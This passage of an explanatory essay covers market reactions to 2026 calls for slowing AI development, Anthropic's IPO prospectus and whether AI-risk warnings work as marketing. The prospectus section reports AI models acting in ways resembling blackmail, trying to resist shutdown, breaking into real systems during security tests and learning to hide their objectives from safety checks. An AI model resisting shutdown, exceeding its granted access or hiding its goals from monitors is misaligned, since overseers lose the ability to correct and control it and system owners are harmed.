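The figures for the companies that buy the chips are also from the morning. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains. They make up a large part of the communication services sector, which closed 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The technology sector, which includes Nvidia, closed 1.67% lower.

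### Lower spending or greater danger

Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors were preparing for lower spending on data centres. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have to keep building to meet demand if AI keeps improving quickly, but if progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and earn money from what they already own. Luria compared this with Amazon after the pandemic, when building fewer warehouses caused its cash flow to surge.

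If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft cut their planned capital expenditure for 2026 by a tenth, they would have more than $70 billion in extra cash, which exceeds their combined free cash flow over the latest twelve months. Chip makers, builders and other suppliers would lose the same amount in sales.

Fear of extinction would have lowered Alphabet's shares as much as Nvidia's. The S&P 500 fell only 0.48%, so investors can't have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point, unless good news offset their fear. Fear of a smaller disaster is also a poor explanation, since health-care shares rose 1.35%.

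Dan Ives, another analyst, did not think spending was in danger. He thought a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic would let Meta and other developers catch up. That could explain why Meta rose, but not why chip makers fell, since companies catching up need chips too. Ives also pointed out that Chinese companies weren't slowing down, and that one of them, Z.AI, had just raised $5 billion.

Luria himself doubted that a slowdown would happen, because no lab had announced it would stop training models. Investors may well have agreed. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, a fall of 3.3% would mean they had raised their estimate of its probability by only about 11 percentage points. President Trump made a legally required slowdown less likely when he called the fear of a robot takeover "a hoax".

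The September pattern is better evidence than the fall in any one share, but chip makers' shares usually move together, so six of them falling on one day is closer to one observation than to six. Lower expected sales can also explain both the February and September losses, without investors believing in extinction. In February they sold companies that AI might replace, and in September they sold companies that depend on others building more AI.

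### What else happened on 14 September

Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. Brent crude oil passed $108 a barrel in the morning as fighting in the Middle East spread, and Saudi Arabia shut an important pipeline. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds reached 5%, and the 30-year yield rose to 5.38%. After Friday's inflation figures, traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday.

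By the end of the day, oil had settled at $105.68, only about 1% higher than on Friday, and investors had already had a day to trade on the inflation figures. Even so, higher oil prices and interest rates could easily explain a fall of half a percent in the S&P 500. They explain much less well why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, since higher interest rates make both companies' future profits less valuable today. Chip makers do tend to fall further than other companies on bad economic news, so part of their loss may have had nothing to do with Amodei.

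The rise in yields is weak evidence that investors feared extinction, because they had just received bad news about inflation, which also raises yields. In February, the 10-year yield fell six basis points to 4.03%. That is consistent with fear of the slump described in the Citrini scenario, but the new tariffs and the trouble at private lenders could also have lowered yields.

### OpenAI's delay and the following weeks

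Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had postponed its first public share sale until 2027, Xinhua reported, while Anthropic apparently still planned to sell shares in the autumn. The safety debate may have contributed to the delay, but falling technology shares and rising interest rates are ordinary reasons to wait. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 13%, far more than Nvidia's. Slower development could reduce OpenAI's future profits, and a later sale would make SoftBank wait longer for its money. Both gave SoftBank's shareholders a reason to sell, and it's unclear from the size of the fall which mattered more.

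It is hard to say how long the effect on chip makers lasted. A share that typically moves 2.5% in a day typically moves about 11% over 20 trading days, so other news can hide a 3.3% fall within weeks, whether or not investors have changed their minds about the warning. Company results caused much bigger moves that autumn. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, over six times their gain on the morning of 14 September.

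Spending plans are a more direct test of Luria's explanation. The four companies' results in late October showed no sign that the call for a slowdown had reduced their spending. However, companies order chips and start construction long in advance, so they had probably committed much of the money for 2026 before Amodei published his essay.

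## Anthropic's prospectus and its sale of shares

Six weeks after Amodei called for slower AI development, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Until then the company had made its warnings in essays, interviews and research papers. On 26 October 2026 it included them in its prospectus, and investors can sue over errors or omissions in a prospectus.

### Why lawyers list so many risks

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Before an American IPO, the company must give investors a prospectus, which describes its business, finances and management. It files the prospectus as part of Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that regulates share sales. The SEC doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the usual notice that no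 regulator has approved the shares or confirmed that the prospectus is accurate.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the prospectus back to the railway manias. The American prospectus comes from the Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929. The act lets people buy shares as risky as they like, provided the seller describes them honestly.

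SEC rules require a prospectus to include a "risk factors" section, which covers the material factors that make the investment risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For events that may never happen, the Supreme Court told judges in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its IPO price, so even a 0.1% chance of losing everything would be an expected loss of $1.5 billion for shareholders, which would be hard to call immaterial.

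If a prospectus omits a material fact and the shares fall, buyers can sue for the difference between the IPO price and the lower price, and an honest mistake is no defence for the company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, and within a week they had traded as low as $73.85. At that price, a successful lawsuit on behalf of every IPO buyer could have cost the company about $9 billion, unless it showed that something else had caused the fall. Specific warnings can also help defeat a claim that an optimistic forecast misled investors. An extra paragraph costs almost nothing, so lawyers list many risks that managers don't expect to happen. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

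Leaving the risk of human extinction out of Anthropic's prospectus would have been odd and legally dangerous. Investors could sue after a disaster short of extinction, or after a frightened government restricted AI, and their lawyers would quote what the company's leaders had said in public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put his P(doom) at between 10% and 25%.

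The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's managers believe in the danger. Suppose their lawyers would include the warning 95% of the time if the managers believed in the danger and 80% of the time if they didn't. A reader who initially put the chance that they believe in it at 50% should then raise it to only 54%. Amodei's essays are better evidence, because no law required him to write them. The prospectus is much stronger evidence that Anthropic told buyers of its shares about the danger.

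### What Anthropic told buyers about the dangers

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Semafor wondered in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) how Anthropic's lawyers would word the end of civilisation as a risk factor. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company warned that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It considers the risk greatest if the systems are misused, turned into weapons, replicated or able to act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan adds that Anthropic acknowledges this concern also exists "within our organization".

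Journalists called these some of the wildest risk factors ever written, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought them too mild. In Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". His judgement and the journalists' can both be right, because they were comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, while he was judging it against how dangerous he thinks the technology is.

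Anthropic also disclosed things that have already happened, which are more informative than statements about what "could" happen. Lawyers have to be careful with the word "could". In 2023 an American appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook for describing the misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it had already occurred.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, lists several of these disclosures. AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown. Amodei had described a laboratory test of this kind in January. Four of the company's models also broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more passwords, changed settings and read somebody's personal information.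 Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. That makes the incidents less alarming as signs of hostile AI, but it doesn't reduce the harm to the owners of the systems.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic said people might use AI to build chemical weapons, and warned that misuse in biology could do even more harm than the cyberattacks criminals have already carried out with AI. In September the company had said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Those attempts don't show that the models would have been much help, which is what uplift trials are meant to test.

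Perhaps the most important warning Anthropic gave investors is that its models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test matching safety measures. The models now write much of the company's code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. If a model had hidden goals, it could weaken the checks meant to catch it or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. According to Nolan, the company also said that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result".

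Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could pay. If the harm also exceeded the company's assets, victims rather than shareholders would bear the remaining losses, so the warning matters more to the public than to the investors it was written for.

Chakravorti objects to this narrow purpose and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. Risk factors deal with harm to an investment, so even a disaster appears in them mainly as a business problem. For example, Anthropic says that an accident with another company's AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that damage Anthropic's business. This matters to investors, but it doesn't indicate how likely the accident is or how many people it would hurt.

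### Contracts for computing power

Most of the other risks are familiar to investors. Anthropic depends on a few large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, and local opposition to data centres could raise its costs. Anthropic is also in court with the Pentagon, which declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models.

The largest ordinary risk is probably that Anthropic has promised to buy more computing power than it will need. Mills puts these commitments at $750 billion and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, give $417 billion for future leases of computing and infrastructure, a figure that probably excludes other kinds of contract. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier.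 At that rate, $750 billion is about 11 years of revenue. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, quotes a phrase about investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

Some of the contracts require Anthropic to make minimum payments even if its customers, who can cut back quickly, don't want the computing power. Missing certain payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements. Suppose a company must pay $100 billion a year for computing and expects $130 billion in revenue. If revenue comes in 30% lower, at $91 billion, the company is $9 billion short before paying any staff, instead of $30 billion ahead. Ordering too little computing power is also a risk. Anthropic says it has underestimated its needs before, and without enough computing power it couldn't train competitive models.

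These contracts make a slowdown expensive for Anthropic, which has asked for one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants the other parts of its slowdown plan to apply to the whole industry. He also describes its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, which the company says it must do to keep up with its rivals. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will slow down only if its competitors do.

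Anthropic's reported loss of over $80 billion in 2026 is less worrying than it looks. Mowshowitz explains that it comes from revaluing notes, a kind of debt, as the company's shares rose in value. He calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of the year.

### How unusual the warnings are

Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. Ortutay compares this with SpaceX, which makes rockets and the Grok AI models and whose risk factors fill 38 of more than 250 pages. Mills counts about 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 in those of Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. At 250 words a minute, Anthropic's would take more than four and a half hours to read.

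The length of a risk-factor section is a poor measure of how dangerous a company is, however. The second-longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Legal disputes, complicated ownership and unusual contracts take many pages to describe, and Anthropic has plenty of each. The SEC considers long lists a nuisance and requires companies to add a summary if their risk factors exceed 15 pages.

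The wording is more distinctive. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If that's right, lawyers for SpaceX, which also trains frontier models, did not think the law required them to go as far. That would make Anthropic's wording slightly better evidence of what its managers believe, but the difference could also be because Anthropic's lawyers had more public warnings by their client to worry about.

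### The sale as a safety measure

The founders' letter to investors is much more hopeful than the risk factors. On its IPO website, Anthropic quotes a passage saying that well-managed AI could speed up science, raise economic growth and bring "cures for major diseases within reach". The founders write that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they started the company largely to help the world get the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents the IPO as a step towards reducing the risks.

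The argument depends on whether other companies would build equally powerful AI anyway. If they would, the world may be safer when a careful company has the money to stay among the leaders, study the best models and influence the rules. But money for Anthropic also pays for more capable models, and its rivals may respond by raising more money and moving faster. The sale reduces danger only if those benefits outweigh the danger added by faster development, and nobody has measured either.

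Public shareholders could also push the company to put profit first. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that critics expect the sale to test Anthropic's commitment to safety. Public shareholders can't easily use their votes to force a change, because a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can also generally choose a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule it.

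Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. The share price may exert stronger pressure, since a falling price makes it harder for a company to raise money and to keep staff paid partly in shares.

On the first day of trading, Amodei told CNBC that safety and progress were among the "central tensions at the heart of the company", according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). He compared recent progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200. He suggested driving at 90, which is still 50% faster than before, and using the rest of the gain to build the model "in the right way".

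### What happened to the shares

On 10 November Anthropic (2026) said it expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the midpoint. Eight days later Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a third more than the earlier midpoint, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders who sold shares. NPR counts another $26 billion from a private sale. Altoona Mirror's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) took the price as a sign of broad enthusiasm for AI shares, despite market uncertainty after an ouster at Nvidia.

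The price then swung wildly.

| Time | Share price | Compared with $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | about $89 | +7% |
| Week of 23 November, lowest | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December, highest | $124.17 | +50% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading. The shares had gained 17% from the IPO price, which is ordinary for an American IPO because banks usually set the price a little below what buyers would pay. People who bought at the first trade were down 13% by the evening. By 24 November the shares had fallen below the IPO price.

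Market reports gave mostly ordinary reasons for the fall and rebound in Anthropic's share price. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) links the fall to a wider decline in technology shares. The rebound, which included a 15.9% gain on 30 November, coincided with debate about the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that joining the Nasdaq-100 index could raise the share price further. Funds that copy the index have to buy every company in it, whatever their managers think of AI, and other investors may buy first to sell to them. Anthropic joins the index on 21 December, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, which also reported the early drop on 4 December.

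The risk factors can't explain these swings. They had been public since 26 October, so buyers at $73.85 and at $124.17 could read the same warnings. Even if investors took a few weeks to absorb the 93 pages, that delay could explain only a fall, and the shares ended up far above where they started.

Calls for a slowdown are a better candidate because they were still in the news, but it's unclear whether they should raise or lower the price. An industry-wide slowdown might hurt Anthropic by leaving it with unwanted computing power, or help it by letting it earn money for longer from its existing models. AiSeek reports only that the debate and the rebound happened at the same time.

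Anthropic's shares hit a record intraday high on 3 December, amid news about possible threats to encryption. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that investors were weighing an industry push for encryption that quantum computers can't break and a statement from American agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. Relief could have lifted Anthropic's shares, but they had already been rising for days. Shares in some computer-security companies rose too, and the push for new encryption may bring them customers as fear increases demand for protection.

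An event study could hardly show whether a warning moved Anthropic's share price. The shares had no price history before 19 November to compare with, and their price varies too much from day to day. If the price typically changes by 8% a day in either direction, a warning would have to move it by about 16% in a day to stand out clearly.

The price also reflects the views of unusually few people. The 980 million shares in the IPO were about 5% of the company. Employees and early investors usually have to wait months before selling, and sceptics who want to bet against a share must first find someone to lend it to them. With so few shares available, the most enthusiastic buyers can set the price even if most investors take the warnings seriously and stay away.

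The sale shows that a company can raise a record sum despite a written warning of existential risk. Two to three weeks after the warning made headlines, buyers wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell, at a higher price. We can't tell whether they would have paid $90 without the warning.

Any effect of the risk factors on investors would have been easiest to see in late October, when the prospectus was new. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, already gave a rough idea of Anthropic's value. Mowshowitz estimates that the value implied by these bets fell by about 4% after news of disappointing third-quarter revenue. The fall would have been larger if the risk factors had badly frightened traders, but most of them had probably heard Amodei's warnings long before they appeared in the prospectus.

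## Are warnings of danger a form of advertising?

Anthropic raised a record sum within a month of warning investors about existential risk, and some critics think such warnings help labs promote themselves. Critics accuse the labs of exaggerating their products' power, distracting from present harms, seeking rules that favour them, or ignoring their own advice. Evidence against one of these accusations can support another.

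### What the critics say

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and adds only that the results will be terrible. He was originally complaining about critics rather than companies. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta. The company tells investors that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things, so someone who warns that Meta has built a "mind-control ray" is repeating the sales pitch. Vice later interviewed Vinsel for a podcast about AI doom.

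On Vinsel's argument, a warning can advertise AI whether or not it is sincere, even if it comes from a professor who owns no shares. Other writers do accuse the labs of acting out of self-interest. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders talk about extinction, they mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such stories win press coverage and impress investors.

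Timnit Gebru and three co-authors worried more about attention than money. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, citing a paper by the four, that asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. They replied that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's useful proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms are already here and come from the people and companies using automated systems. The four wanted rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

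Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, but the example is fair. But it doesn't rule out that present harms would have received more attention without the talk of extinction. Testing that would take experiments on readers.

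David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. At its latest rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in less than three hours, but a start-up with annual sales of $40 million would spend half its revenue complying.

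Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had written about his "appropriate fears" of AI, according to Market Briefs. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", though Fortune (2025) notes that Hoffman's firm owns part of the company. Amodei's best point was that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with revenue below $500 million a year, so most start-ups avoid its costs. A large company could still support a mild law in the hope of avoiding a strict one.

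Max Tegmark makes almost the opposite charge to Vinsel's, because he thinks the danger is real. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, he writes that the company's leaders "wear two faces". He says they warn the public about self-improving AI while privately telling investors that their lead in building it is a competitive advantage. The institute cites a leaked 2023 presentation that promised investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". It also says that in 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause unsafe development.

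Critics could make the same complaint about OpenAI. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for a share sale within a fortnight.

When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check whether he keeps this promise, because Anthropic decides when it is confident. The company usually defends itself by saying that rivals would build the same systems less carefully. That argument is consistent with both warning of danger and racing to build the systems, but any lab could use it to justify almost any speed.

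Sacks and Tegmark disagree about how Anthropic has affected regulation. Sacks mainly blames it for a "frenzy" of state laws, while the Future of Life Institute says it helped to weaken California's first major AI safety bill and drafted a federal bill that would undercut the states. Both could be partly right if Anthropic wants moderate rules. By November 2026 Sacks was also accusing Anthropic of racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone, which is close to Tegmark's charge. Proof that Amodei believes his warnings would count against the idea that he invented them to sell AI, but it would make Tegmark's accusation more serious.

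### What investors told Axios

In the week Jacob Coxon resigned, Axios asked investors and analysts whether they worried about an AI apocalypse. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, answered "No". He says in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* that whether a company might end civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings.

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger might even help AI companies, because if models are powerful enough to be a threat, companies and governments that could once choose whether to buy AI will have to buy it to defend themselves. He said such attention is "what you want" when a company is preparing to sell shares.

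Singh's argument works best for dangers that customers can buy protection against. A bank that fears AI-assisted hacking can buy an AI system to find the holes in its software before hackers do. But it can't buy anything from Anthropic that would protect it if Anthropic lost control of a superintelligence. Warnings about cyberattacks and similar threats are therefore more likely to bring in orders than warnings about extinction.

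Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said investors' opinions were "all over the map". Some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in an AI company, shrinking the other shareholders' stakes. If the government received free new shares equal to a quarter of the existing ones, everyone else's stake would lose a fifth of its value.

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about ordinary failures. His example was CrowdStrike, the cybersecurity company whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. Its shares lost about a third of their value within weeks. An investor can estimate the cost of such a failure and sell the shares, but Axios notes that existential risk is hard to hedge.

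These are only four people, and Singh was describing how customers might behave, not reporting purchases. The interviews suggest that one warning can have opposite effects on different investors, and that many investors hardly consider extinction even though alarming news about AI is plentiful. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles about AI's negative impacts, and the three American outlets with the most articles were Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider.

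### Warnings from before there was anything to sell

The leaders of AI labs began warning about the danger long before they had products to sell, which suggests they didn't invent it as advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and Anthropic was founded more than seven years later. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

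Journalists were also writing about fears about AI before the labs had anything to sell. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study of New York Times coverage over the 30 years to 2016, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for uses such as healthcare.

Alexander also retells a story from 2017, when Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI, suggested that AI labs form a coalition to avoid a dangerous race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money. If Hedley's account is accurate, at least one of OpenAI's leaders did not see the warnings as a way to raise money.

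This is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the danger. It is weaker evidence about why his company repeats the warning now, since a company can hold a belief for years and start publicising it when that becomes useful. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between the company's founding and July 2025. The table shows the counts around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

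| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| risk | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

OpenAI wrote about safety six times as often in the year after ChatGPT's release as in the year before. One would expect this from marketing, but also from a company with millions of new users, which has more safety problems to write about and more regulators to answer. The counts are also totals, so they rise when a company publishes more. Wilfley and colleagues interpret the near absence of the word "ethics" as a sign of ethics-washing, which means using moral language to improve a reputation rather than to limit conduct. That supports part of Gebru's complaint, though "safety" on OpenAI's website covers many present harms, including child abuse.

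### Warnings from people outside the labs

Many people warn about AI without owning any of it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio has worked mainly in universities.

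People outside the labs who warn of danger may have other interests, such as grants, fame or the survival of a non-profit they run. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it. But their interests are much smaller than the fortunes at stake in the labs, and don't easily explain why so many people in different jobs give the same warning.

Yann LeCun doesn't fit the advertising theory well. He now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander, and says he isn't worried. If fear were an easy way to sell AI, he would be giving up free publicity. But he also has a commercial reason for his position, since he has long argued that today's language models are a dead end and is trying to build something different.

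Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the extinction scenarios absurd but still considers Coxon a useful witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. That seems right, because someone can be honest and well informed about colleagues' beliefs even if those beliefs are wrong.

None of this answers Vinsel. If an exaggerated warning advertises AI whoever gives it, thousands of unpaid academics would make the problem worse.

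### What a warning costs the speaker

People who give up money to deliver a warning are more believable than people who might profit from one. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this could cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI dropped the demand after it became public. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic two months before its shares began trading.

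But both men were leaving, so their sacrifices are evidence that they were sincere, not that their employers were. OpenAI's agreements suggest that it did not welcome every warning. Former employees complained to American regulators in 2024 that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. A company that profited from fear might be expected to let its staff talk about such problems, although it might still want to control what they said.

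Warnings also bring companies political trouble. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said that an Anthropic safety researcher's statement in September might complicate the share sale. Sacks said that the sale "must be paused" until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. After the prospectus appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei, arguing that the risks needed more scrutiny before they became tied to public markets, but the sale went ahead.

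A warning can be costly to a company even if it makes regulation only slightly more likely. Suppose a warning raises by one percentage point the chance of a law that would cut Anthropic's value by 30%. With the company worth $1.75 trillion, as it was after its first day of trading, the expected cost is about $5 billion. That would be very expensive for an advertisement, but the warning would recover the cost if it also raised the company's value by 0.3%, a gain nobody could detect in such a volatile share. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the costs they see whether a company gains from its warnings.

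### What companies say when they are selling

If warnings of danger helped sell AI, we would expect companies to use them in their advertisements. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, studied more than 70 television commercials for AI in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with people using AI to organise book clubs and write fan letters. He still thinks that talk of extinction helps sell AI, because investors will pay more for the most powerful technology in history. This could work if the labs frighten investors while reassuring customers, but customers also see the warnings in the news.

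The chief executives' essays are also mostly hopeful. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* with Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, both from 2024. Each essay mentions risks, explains why they needn't prevent a wonderful future, and so makes the companies building AI seem indispensable without mentioning their revenue or rivals. Barkett studied only the texts, not whether they persuaded anyone. If the essays did attract investors, they probably did so more through promises than fear.

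Large publicly traded companies rarely mention the most extreme dangers. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies. Among the top hundred, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Of the 13 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two that it might act against human goals. None of the hundred mentioned the danger of companies racing at the expense of safety.

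Boards and lawyers at these companies evidently don't regard talk of rogue AI as an easy way to impress shareholders. The result also counts against the idea that AI developers as a group use future dangers to hide present ones, because they acknowledged discrimination far more often than rogue AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded when the researchers chose their sample in December 2025, so the study leaves out two of the companies that critics accuse most often.

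*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found something similar in American annual reports. About 43% of companies described AI as a material risk, but they wrote mainly about lawsuits and competitors.

### Whether labs that warn raise more money

OpenAI and Anthropic have warned about extinction and raised enormous sums, but they have also built some of the best models, which could explain the funding. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the rise in AI investment, and they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. There are too few frontier labs to compare those that warned with equally good ones that did not.

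Concern about safety clearly attracted some early investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million. Elon Musk gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, partly because he feared what Google might do with AI. Both had warned about AI themselves, so they didn't need advertising to convince them it was powerful. They wanted people who shared their fear to build it, and the founders' warnings attracted their money because they thought those warnings were sincere.

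Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, though it had not sold anything. Its name refers to both the promise and the danger of AI, but investors may have been betting on Sutskever, who had helped to invent much of modern AI.

A sincere warning can also attract investors who don't share the fear. Suppose an investor thinks a lab will be worth $5 trillion if its models can soon do most office work, and $500 billion if they can't. If the investor estimates a 20% chance of success, the lab is worth $1.4 trillion. Then several of its researchers say they are frightened by what they have built. The investor raises the estimated chance of success to 25% and the estimated chance of extinction by one percentage point. The lab is now worth about $1.61 trillion, or 15% more, because the higher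 chance of success adds more to its value than the added risk of extinction subtracts.

The researchers in this example did not intend to advertise, and the investor did not have to think them dishonest. The gain depends on the investor learning something new about the models, so a tenth warning from the same lab should add much less than the first. AI shares showed no obvious rise after Coxon resigned. Fear of regulation could also cancel the gain. If the investor thought the warning had created a 26% chance of a law that would halve the lab's value, the lab would be worth no more than before.

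## Polls and votes: hope for cures, fear of the technology

Most Americans don't share the critics' view that warnings about AI are marketing. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown. About half thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products look powerful or important, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

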